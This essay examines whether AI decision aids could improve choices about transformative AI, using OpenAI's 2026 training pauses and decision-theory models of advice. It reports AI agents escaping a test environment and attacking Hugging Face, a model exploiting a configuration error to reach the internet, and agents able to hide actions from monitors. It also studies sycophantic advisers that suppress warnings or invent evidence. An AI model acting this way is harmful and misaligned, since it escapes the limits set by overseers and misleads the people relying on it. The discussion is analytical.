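# Whether AI can help people make better decisions before transformative AI arrives

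## The decisions at stake and the kinds of AI help proposed

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it within years or decades argue that governments, companies and the public will have to make unusually difficult decisions before it arrives, and that AI systems might help with them. A system might estimate how likely an event is, check a claim, look for flaws in a plan, or search for terms that two rivals could both accept. It might also flatter its users, mislead them, or leave them less able to judge for themselves. Research on the question draws on forecasting, psychology, computer science and philosophy.

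### Restarting a training run

In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide when to restart the largest training run it had planned. A month earlier, some of its AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back the largest run for longer. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, that it first wanted to use smaller runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, which means that a model behaves as its developers intend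 and stays responsive to human oversight. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. Four days later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new safety and security requirements were in place and that some smaller experimental runs would stay on hold.

This decision depended partly on the facts of whether the new isolation would hold and how current models behaved when they had a chance to cheat. OpenAI built decoy tests out of the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of them when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra, the company's new model, never did. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about the present Astra, and the training run on hold was for future versions. On September 9, OpenAI also added a caveat to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of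 observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The state of the company's own defences was uncertain too. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw through which agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

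OpenAI also needed to forecast what a model would be able to do after more training, how soon another agent would find a gap, and what its own researchers would do with idle machines. The last of these mattered when, on August 7, the company put extra restrictions on Astra because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, within the reinforcement learning work the company analysed, the share of processors going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so a forecast that restricting one model would slow the whole laboratory in proportion would have been badly wrong.

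Another question is how much added safety would justify a delay. The new monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two executives who agreed on every probability could still disagree about the restart, if one cared more about the defences a stronger model might help build and the other about a small chance of losing control of it. Some insiders do not think the chance is small. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A better forecast might change that estimate, but people would still have to decide what risk is worth taking.

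OpenAI also had rivals to consider. Four days before its announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both slow down. OpenAI still paused alone, which suggests that the textbook payoffs fit only loosely, since a short pause may do a company little harm and an accident may do it a lot. What AI could contribute depends on how loosely they fit. If each laboratory would slow down once it was sure the others would too, better information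 could provide that assurance. If each would cheat even then, they need enforcement.

### Who else has to decide

AI companies repeatedly face versions of this choice when they decide what to train, whom to give access, how much to disclose, and how long to study a model before using it to build the next one. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop its successors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

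Governments decide whether to restrain their own companies when another state may not do the same. In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. His argument combines a forecast about Chinese policy with a value judgement that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. An adviser could usefully examine the forecast without settling the value judgement.

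Legislatures choose which of these matters to put into law. Massachusetts has considered mandatory outside audits of AI companies, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat such proposals. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the company's request that California change SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, to require developers to monitor models during training. Amodei has given Congress a set of principles, one of which would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In each of these places, a company that the law would bind has been among those trying to influence legislators.

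Voters choose the officials, often with little information beyond what companies disclose. Individuals also make their own decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought the AI race was reckless, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Most people face smaller decisions, such as whether to retrain for another job or believe a chatbot's advice about a symptom.

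### What a decision aid is

A decision aid is an AI system that informs, checks or structures a decision that people still make. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, identifies two kinds as especially promising. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen. For example, OpenAI's managers could have asked a forecasting system in August how likely an agent was to reach the open internet within three months of the restart, and how likely that would be with four more weeks of preparation. Coordination tools help several parties reach, monitor or keep an agreement. For example, a system could verify whether rival laboratories are all observing a joint pause without revealing any laboratory's secrets to the others.

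In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he proposed for the limit is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that such a rule would be hard to apply because each laboratory uses different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the score. A coordination tool would have to deal with this problem, since laboratories need a measure that is comparable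 across all of them before anyone can verify an agreement.

The words "that people still make" matter in the definition because advice turns into a decision once time is short and a default is in place. OpenAI maintains that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents write for researchers. But when its new automated monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages several teams, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. People make that decision, but in practice the system makes it unless somebody can rebut the alarm in time. The rule is probably sensible, since a needless pause does less harm than a missed attack.

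Helping one person make better decisions also does not necessarily help society. An accurate forecast of a rival's progress would help the laboratory that bought it, but might lead that laboratory to race harder. 80,000 Hours concedes that groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain illegitimate advantages over groups without them, in the extreme case enough to seize power. It answers that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding and failed cooperation, and far fewer from malice, and that wide access to the tools would limit the danger. The claim about what causes harmful decisions is a guess, as 80,000 Hours more or less admits. Wide access would take effort, because the most powerful actors get the best technology by default.

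### Where the idea comes from

People have hoped that computers would improve human judgement since at least 1960. That year, J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much early computing research, published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, for which he had logged his own working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that people set the goals and judge the results while machines do the routine work in between. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for improving the whole system of a person together with language, tools, methods and training. On that view, a good tool may achieve very little if its user is untrained.

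Licklider left the goals to people, but philosophers later asked whether a machine could help with those too. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagined software that takes a user's moral principles and works out which available action fits them best, drawing on more information and applying the principles more consistently than the user could alone. One worry is that someone with bad principles would get bad advice. Another is that people could follow the advice without understanding it. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) instead proposed a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning and leaves the conclusion to the user.

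Language models turned this thought experiment into a plan. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term effects of AI, suggested much of it to others. Lukas Finnveden thanked him for many of the ideas in Forethought's *Project ideas*, published on January 3, 2024, so Shulman's suggestions go back at least to 2023. Finnveden's most practical point was that a developer can test a model by training it only on text from before a certain date and then asking it about later events. Human experts can't be tested this way because nobody can control what they have already heard. People have some reason to trust a model that keeps getting such questions right. Finnveden granted that ethics and much of philosophy have no known answers to check against, but he hoped that methods proven on checkable questions would carry over. He also worried that, although groups have so far needed roughly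 accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, people who hand all their decisions to capable machines could keep their power even as their own beliefs become less accurate.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also credits Shulman with first suggesting the idea. Todd's *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* presented it as an idea for new organisations, which could begin with conventional problems in fields like finance and build up to questions such as the probability that a given system isn't aligned. He proposed a free version for political leaders, so that they would already be used to the tool when a huge decision about AI regulation arrived. Both men wanted the work to start early, so that the help would exist before the dangers it was meant to address.

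### Good decisions and good luck

In September 2026, weeks after the restart, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The incident does not necessarily mean that the August decision was wrong.

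A decision is good when it suits the decider's aims, given what the decider knew or could have found out at the time. The outcome also depends on luck, so a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was good. People find it hard to judge the two separately. When Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate, the students gave higher ratings when the patient lived, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

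Suppose, for illustration, that good advice cuts the chance of a serious incident after a restart from 10% to 5%. Then 95% of restarts would go smoothly with the advice and 90% without it, so one smooth restart is almost no evidence that the advice helped. To detect the difference at the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 400 restarts with the advice and as many without. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI expects to need further pauses as the technology develops, but there will presumably be too few for such a test.

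The alternative is to judge how the decision was made: which options the decision-makers considered, whether their probabilities were reasonable, and whether the choice matched their stated aims. Outsiders can't do much of this for the August restart. In its two posts about the restart, OpenAI lists the safeguards it required, but it gives no probability of another escape and doesn't say what result would have kept the run on hold.

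So researchers measure parts of the problem, and each method provides different evidence. With a mathematical model, they can prove that advice helps under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold anywhere. Forecasting benchmarks score hundreds of predictions against real events, which averages out much of the luck, but a good forecast improves a decision only if someone uses it. A randomised experiment can show that an aid caused people to choose better, usually on tasks with known answers and low stakes. Logs from deployed assistants record people working on real problems, but not what they would have done without the assistant. Crisis simulations can put officials under something like the pressure of August 2026, but there is no true outcome to check their choices against. Reports from companies and governments describe decisions with real stakes, but they cover one case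 at a time and often come from the people who ran the project. A working prototype shows that someone can build the tool. It is hard to imagine a controlled experiment on decisions as large as the restart, so any claim that AI would improve them has to rely on results from smaller, simpler settings, and someone has to judge each time whether those results still apply.

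## The argument for building decision aids early

The case for starting now has four premises: much of the danger from advanced AI comes from mistakes that better-informed people would avoid, AI can help people avoid them, work done today can make that help arrive sooner, and getting it sooner does more good than harm. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the transition to advanced AI, has argued for all four. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat this work as part of differential AI development, which means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI so that they arrive before the dangerous capabilities they are meant to address. For instance, a system that can verify a joint pause is most useful if it exists before the models that would make a pause necessary.

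### Mistakes that better information would prevent

Lukas Finnveden roughly quantifies the first premise in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means the ways people find out what is true. He thinks the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the chance that it will. His own estimate of that chance would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He calls such failures "unforced errors" and thinks most of the risk of human extinction comes from them.

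This is one person's judgement about a world in which people already have reasonable beliefs. A real tool would only partly correct people's beliefs. In a made-up example, the risk is estimated at 20% but would fall to 8% if everyone who mattered saw it accurately. If the risk falls in proportion, a tool that closed a quarter of the gap between their current beliefs and accurate ones would lower it to 17%. That would still be an enormous benefit, but much less than halving the risk.

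The main objection is that leaders often knowingly take risks because their incentives are bad. Some events in 2026 support this. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his estimate of the danger, and the company chose a shorter delay than its chief executive had recommended. 80,000 Hours accepts that people sometimes see a problem and still fail to act or coordinate. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders fight a war despite the existence of a less harmful settlement, it is often because they can't share information or make reliable commitments.

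Beliefs and incentives are hard to separate, though. A laboratory has reason to continue when G > d × L, where G is what it gains by continuing, d is how much its own decision adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and L is how much it would lose in one. If the laboratory underestimates d, a better forecast could change its choice. But a laboratory that expects its rivals to continue regardless can believe that the total risk is 10% and that its own d is a fraction of a percentage point. Convincing it that the total is 20% might hardly change d. Evidence about what its rivals would do if it stopped could change d a lot, and so could an agreement that bound them. The objection therefore leaves much of the premise intact, but it is a reason to put more emphasis on coordination tools and less on forecasting.

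Some leaders may not want better advice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. Officials who choose advisers this way would probably choose software on the same grounds.

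### Whether AI can improve judgement

In a 2026 essay on how AI could change the way people work out what to believe, Forethought gives two reasons for optimism. AI will think much faster and more cheaply than people do, and it can carry knowledge out of the specialist communities where it tends to get stuck. One reader replied that AI systems already do both, but that this has helped surprisingly little outside fields like coding and mathematics. The reader still couldn't trust an AI to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable.

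AI may improve more slowly at strategy and philosophy than at coding and mathematics because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer before the model earns a reward. A computer can run code or check a formal proof in seconds, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a twenty-year strategy was wise or an argument in ethics is sound. Developers will presumably extend this kind of training to every field that has fast checks, including manipulating people, since a user's approval arrives at once. If strategy and philosophy lag behind, AI will create hard decisions faster than it helps people make them.

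Finnveden had already described a similar gap. He contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building usually has better feedback, suits precise mathematical models and splits more easily into specialised parts. Understanding requires people to combine messy information from many fields and correct for political bias. He infers that the two need partly different methods, so developers could deliberately advance understanding. The same differences explain why understanding would fall behind without that effort, so the objection supports doing the work as much as it casts doubt on it.

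One reason to think the work can succeed is that some strategic questions have answers that arrive soon enough to learn from. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, another essay from 2026, predicts that automated research will improve forecasting tools without serious trouble over what counts as a right answer. It makes an exception for very long-run forecasts, whose answers come too late to train on. For such cases, Finnveden suggests scalable oversight, methods for judging AI work that people could not have produced or fully checked themselves. For example, a person might have a system break its argument into small steps and then spot-check some of them. This supplies a training signal where real-world outcomes provide none, so it should help most in the fields with the worst feedback.

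Another reply to Forethought's essay suggested that finding out what is true is mostly a matter of checking: tracing a claim to its source, seeing what the claim depends on, and collecting the best arguments on each side. AI could do much more of this than people have time for, and it wouldn't need any special insight. This is probably the best answer to the objection, and also the most modest. Developers can train AI to check sources because a source either supports a claim or it doesn't.

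Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is more optimistic. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he argues that the technical challenges look "very much doable" and that people who overrate their own judgement are likely to dismiss other approaches. He may be right about the sceptics, but his evidence comes from two kinds of task where somebody can check the result. AI has done surprisingly well in some forecasting experiments and has begun to automate online research.

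The conceptual questions remain. A system rewarded when people find its explanations clarifying may learn to be persuasive instead, as Forethought acknowledges. It calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. People might give enormous resources to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Using a second AI to judge the first helps only if errors shrink from one round to the next, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that he has repeatedly complained that philosophers are overconfident and underestimate how hard their subject is. In Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he and Moorhouse discussed whether AI's wisdom must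 lag dangerously behind its technical ability.

The premise is much more secure for some decisions, and often for some parts of a single decision, than for others. For example, OpenAI could have checked an AI adviser's forecasts of agent escapes against later events, but not the adviser's recommendations about how much risk was worth taking.

### Bringing the tools forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to make a useful application arrive sooner. One is to provide data. Someone who wants AI to catch bad decisions could collect examples of identified errors, and someone who wants to automate a field of research could save its working notes and conversations, which researchers usually throw away. This category also includes benchmarks, which score a system's performance, giving developers a target and sometimes letting the system practise without human help.

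Decision aids can be improved with better scaffolding, the software that developers put around a trained model, for example to make it search, draft, criticise its draft and try again. The next model may make such an improvement obsolete, but a few months of better performance could still matter if they fell at a critical time. As AI takes over more research, the people who allocate compute, or processing power, will increasingly decide which applications advance, so it helps to persuade company leaders and governments early to allocate some to decision aids. Removing barriers to adoption also helps, because a tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy or a trusted name before an institution will use it.

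One objection is that companies will build anything valuable anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of this. They find it hard to imagine speeding up a key application by decades, and for the most obviously profitable ones they expect a speedup of weeks or a few months at most. They think many months or even years are possible for tools that are harder to envision or have fewer paying customers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of forecasting, where traders will pay for predictions about markets, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things well.

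Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses four reasons why a charity's funding for such tools might have little lasting effect. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also invest less in a tool if a charity funds it, so progress would return to its old path once the charity stops. Automation may later let anyone reproduce the charity's work for almost nothing. Or the work may become irrelevant, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived. Forethought answers that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at the right moment.

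One argument for building decision aids early is that small speed-ups matter more when AI progress is fast. Suppose that a tool might arrive anywhere from 24 months before a danger to 24 months after it, with every gap equally likely. Making the tool arrive three months sooner would then change which comes first with a probability of 3 in 48, or about 6%. If faster AI progress narrowed the range to six months either way, the same three months would change the order with a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%. This assumes that early work would still make the tool arrive three months sooner. It might save less time than that if it consisted of programming that AI can soon do in an afternoon.

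Some early work on decision aids is worth more than other work, because the limits on these tools change over time. According to Forethought, the main limit two years ago was the quality of the underlying models, and now it is increasingly how much effort people put into development. Once AI can do most of that development, the limits will be compute, users' trust and the ability to tell good answers from bad. Scaffolding written today will probably lose its value quickly. Records of human judgement and working relationships with government departments should stay valuable for longer, because they take human time to produce however capable the models are.

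### Which preparations cannot wait

A more radical version of "the market will do it" is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will do it. The reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligence would make other preparations pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, or in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster.

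Proponents of building decision aids early reject waiting for more capable AI when problems could arise before that AI is available to help. AI could disrupt public reasoning before it is good enough to help manage the disruption. A person could also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power. Other opportunities to act also close early. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, political terms last for years, and leaders who will have to decide quickly need to learn the background beforehand.

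Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising to share power and benefits whichever of them reaches superintelligence first. To most people, a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them, because each additional share adds less value than the one before. If the value of a share were its square root, for example, the guaranteed 20% would be worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to sign.

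Finnveden argues that people may welcome a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs, but oppose it once they learn that it won't. A company and its regulator could therefore agree, before either sees a forecast, which forecasting system to consult and which result would keep a training run on hold.

Giving government staff access to capable AI models is also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest publicly available models. New procurement rules and staff training would have to come well before a crisis to help during it.

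### Reasoning that reinforces itself

The effects of early work would last longer if good reasoning led to more good reasoning, which is the path-dependence claim in Forethought's 2026 essay. People with reliable information and tools can better recognise what would improve their reasoning further, while people without them can't tell which sources deserve trust and so find it harder to improve their reasoning. The essay gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of reasoning getting better in this way, and cults that cut members off from doubting friends as an example of it getting worse. It also describes two feedback loops specific to AI. Text that models write becomes training data for later models, and the behaviour of early systems shapes what users expect and will pay for.

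If a society gains a 10-point lead on some scale of reasoning quality, and each round of tool-building multiplies that lead by a fixed factor of 1.2, the lead grows to about 25 points after five rounds. If the factor is 0.8, the lead shrinks to about 3 points. Forethought's argument depends on the factor staying above 1 for a good while, but Forethought gives no estimate of it.

There are reasons to think it often falls below 1. Keeping up good or bad standards takes effort, and people adapt. Liars become subtler as audiences get better at spotting lies, and audiences that have lost trust look for new ways to check what they are told. Forethought replies that AI will make sustained effort much easier, and that people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes their surroundings much faster. That reply is more convincing for decline than for improvement, as Forethought more or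 less concedes in a footnote to the essay. It also depends on defenders staying slow, although they could use AI too.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem for the idea that a whole civilisation tips towards good or bad reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, but the Scientific Revolution took place on the same continent in much the same period. Good and bad reasoning each sustained themselves for generations without either taking over, which fits better with feedback loops that operate inside communities. The AI-specific loops might change that, but the evidence is thin. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, in which Gooen imagines people whose AI systems help them keep false beliefs indefinitely, is labelled "speculative fiction".

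Path dependence could also be a reason for caution. A mediocre tool that wins trust early might recommend itself over better rivals and become difficult to replace. Forethought answers that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, so careful people would gain little by not building one. That is persuasive if their tool is better, but they may have trouble knowing whether it is in fields where nobody can readily check the answers.

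### Faster AI, concentrated power and the case for slowing down

Work on some decision aids would probably do very little to bring dangerous AI closer. Forethought notes in its appendices that negotiation software would affect the general pace of AI mainly in two ways, speeding it up by adding to the excitement and slowing it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. 80,000 Hours adds that billions of dollars already go into making AI more capable, while only a handful of projects build tools of this kind. The same amount of money therefore makes a much larger proportional difference to the tools than to AI capabilities.

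The problem is harder for tools that reason well in general. A reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics* noted that good research is largely working out what the problem is, what people already know and what follows from it. Anything that made AI better at this would also make it more capable, perhaps by just as much, although the reader doubted that the two gains would be quite equal. A method that taught models sound strategy without quick feedback would answer the objection about training, and AI companies would want it badly. Narrow tools that trace sources or verify agreements carry less of this risk. 80,000 Hours likewise prefers fact-checkers to tools built on strategic planning, which it considers a dangerous ability.

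Small groups could also use the tools to gain power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry in particular about tools for making binding commitments, because a group that can bind itself to carry out a threat is well placed to extort others. Forethought describes a slower route, in which whoever has the best information turns it into money or political influence and uses that to keep their advantage.

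80,000 Hours' reply that few people are malicious only partly answers this worry, because a group can concentrate power while sincerely believing that it is the responsible one. Forethought similarly argues that information can be distorted without anyone intending it. For example, a company might train a model partly on its own profits without recognising the bias this introduces. Wide access to tools would help, and the later section on tool designs covers ways to provide it. But access helps less when others can use a thousand times as much compute to run their tools.

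Some people think building decision aids matters less than slowing AI down, because some of the hardest questions can't be rushed, even with better software. Forethought counts slowing risky work as part of differential AI development too, but thinks speeding up good uses is more promising. Nearly everyone can support a beneficial tool, and a small team can build one without permission. Efforts to slow AI down meet opposition, and when one developer holds back, another may do the work instead.

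The pauses of 2026 complicate that argument. OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic postponed a run, and neither company waited for a consensus. But these delays lasted days or weeks, and only a few executives could order them. It is still easier for an outsider who wants to help to start building a tool than to bring about a pause.

Holding back a dangerous model by a month gives a tool as much of a head start as finishing the tool a month early, provided the tool isn't held back too. Forethought thinks developers could build many useful tools on today's models, so a pause needn't delay them. Good verification tools would also make a pause easier to agree on. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing the fastest stretch of progress, through regulation or by having a leading country use its lead to be careful. They also suggest speeding up some algorithmic research now to leave less room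 for sudden improvement later, which anyone who wants a pause will find hard to accept.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much the tools can be expected to achieve. In the exchange beneath *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a critic worried that company leaders would read such proposals, conclude that the problem was under control, and push ahead. A co-author replied that the aim was to help at the margin and that partial measures would still need some luck. The co-author thought slower development, including a global pause, would probably help too, but doubted that even a very long pause would make the risk very low, since a society's reasoning can improve or worsen over decades. If that is right, a pause and better tools would complement each other. The critic's worry still stands, because a company could cite the tools as its reason not to pause.

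### How many people should work on it

80,000 Hours would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people working in this area. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) should focus on AI applications today, and that more than half might do so later.

The two figures are closer than they seem. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include applications aimed at particular dangers, such as automated alignment research, information security and detecting new pathogens, while 80,000 Hours leaves these out of its figure and treats them under other problems. One figure is also a share and the other a head count. In a field of 1,000 people, 30% would be 300.

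80,000 Hours drew extensively on Forethought's article and accepts most of its argument, but it sees few job openings and no well-tested route to success for the individuals it advises. It expects some projects to achieve very little and others to do harm, so it wants a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people to explore the area before many more follow. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put more weight on what AI will soon be able to do. If AI will do most of the important work, a person who steers some of that work towards safety could have far more effect than one who does safety work by hand. They add that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas in politics they would be competing for a few positions of influence. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it may be underrating the area. How much it is doing so depends largely on how much of what a newcomer builds this year will still be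 useful after the next few generations of models.

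## Mathematical models of when advice improves a decision

Advice has value to a decision-maker only if it could change what they do. Decision theorists measure this value, called the value of information, as the expected loss from choosing without the advice minus the expected loss from choosing with it, assuming the person uses it as well as possible. It is never negative, because the person can ignore the advice. In practice, people can use advice poorly and make worse decisions as a result, and several models from 2026 describe how.

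### Restarting or waiting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can resume a training run or wait. There is a 20% chance that its safeguards are inadequate. Resuming leads to a loss of 100 if they are inadequate and no loss if they are adequate, while waiting always leads to a loss of 10. The expected loss from resuming is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so without advice the company waits and loses 10. It should resume only if the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is below 10%.

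If the company consults an AI adviser that flags 90% of inadequate cases and wrongly flags 10% of adequate ones, it will see a flag 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time. After a flag, the chance that safeguards are inadequate is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. Without a flag, it is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. The company therefore waits after a flag and resumes otherwise, and its expected loss is 0.26 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.6. The adviser reduces the expected loss by 5.4. A perfect adviser would reduce it by 8, since the company would wait only in the 20% of cases where safeguards were inadequate.

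The adviser's value depends on a person's starting belief. It is worth 7.2 to someone who starts at 10%. It is worth nothing to someone who starts at 50% or more, who would wait even if the adviser raised no flag, or to someone who starts below about 1.2%, who would resume even if it raised one. People who disagree strongly about the risks of AI may fall into these two groups. An adviser would have to be much more accurate than this one to change what either group does.

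Two sources of information can also be worth more together than separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%.

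### An adviser that flatters

If the company's adviser suppresses half of its flags at random because managers dislike them, it flags 45% of inadequate cases and 5% of adequate ones. If the company still assumes the old rates, it resumes whenever the adviser is silent. It waits 13% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.3, and resumes with inadequate safeguards 11% of the time, for an expected loss of 11. The total is 12.3, so the company would be better off with no adviser.

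A company that knew the true rates would work out that the risk is still 0.11 / 0.87, or 12.6%, when the adviser is silent. That is above its limit, so it would wait whatever the adviser reported, at a cost of 10. Knowing about the flattery therefore protects the company from harm, but it still gains nothing from the advice. A company that suspects nothing does better with this adviser than without it as long as the adviser suppresses less than about 35% of its flags.

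In a long conversation, flattery can build on itself because the user's latest opinion shapes the next reply. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a question with two possible answers. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. The simulated user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but assumes the chatbot is impartial. When every reply was flattering, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even when only one reply in ten was flattering, more users became that sure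 of the false answer than with an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Banning invented evidence helped, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning users about the flattery also helped, but they had to infer from the replies how often it happened. With both remedies, users still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the replies were flattering.

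Well-informed users are at less risk than the paper's title suggests. Most of the harm is to users who misunderstand how the chatbot works, like the company that trusts the old rates. Probability theory also limits how many of the warned users can be misled. Averaged over the levels of flattery they consider possible, at most about 1 in 99 can ever become 99% sure of the false answer. That could still be many people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

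Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about an AI that draws its examples from the user's own guess instead of from the world. Users on average consider each hypothesis as likely after such an exchange as before, so the group has learned nothing. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess becomes increasingly confident in it. This happens even to an unbiased user, as long as she believes the examples are a fair sample.

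### Copies that agree

A careful company might ask a second adviser. Suppose both advisers are honest, have the original error rates and make mistakes independently. The odds that the safeguards are inadequate start at 1 to 4, and each adviser's silence divides them by nine. If both stay silent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, a risk of 0.3%. But if the second adviser is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, its silence adds no information, and the risk is still 2.7%. Treating sources as independent when they share evidence or errors is a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

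Mistaking two copies for independent advisers is harmless here, because the company would resume whether the risk was 0.3% or 2.7%. The mistake would matter if resuming with inadequate safeguards cost 1,000. The company should then resume only if the risk is below 1%, so silence from two independent advisers would be enough, but silence from one would not. If the company made the mistake, it would expect an average cost of 5.5, but its actual average cost would be 22.6, more than twice the cost of always waiting.

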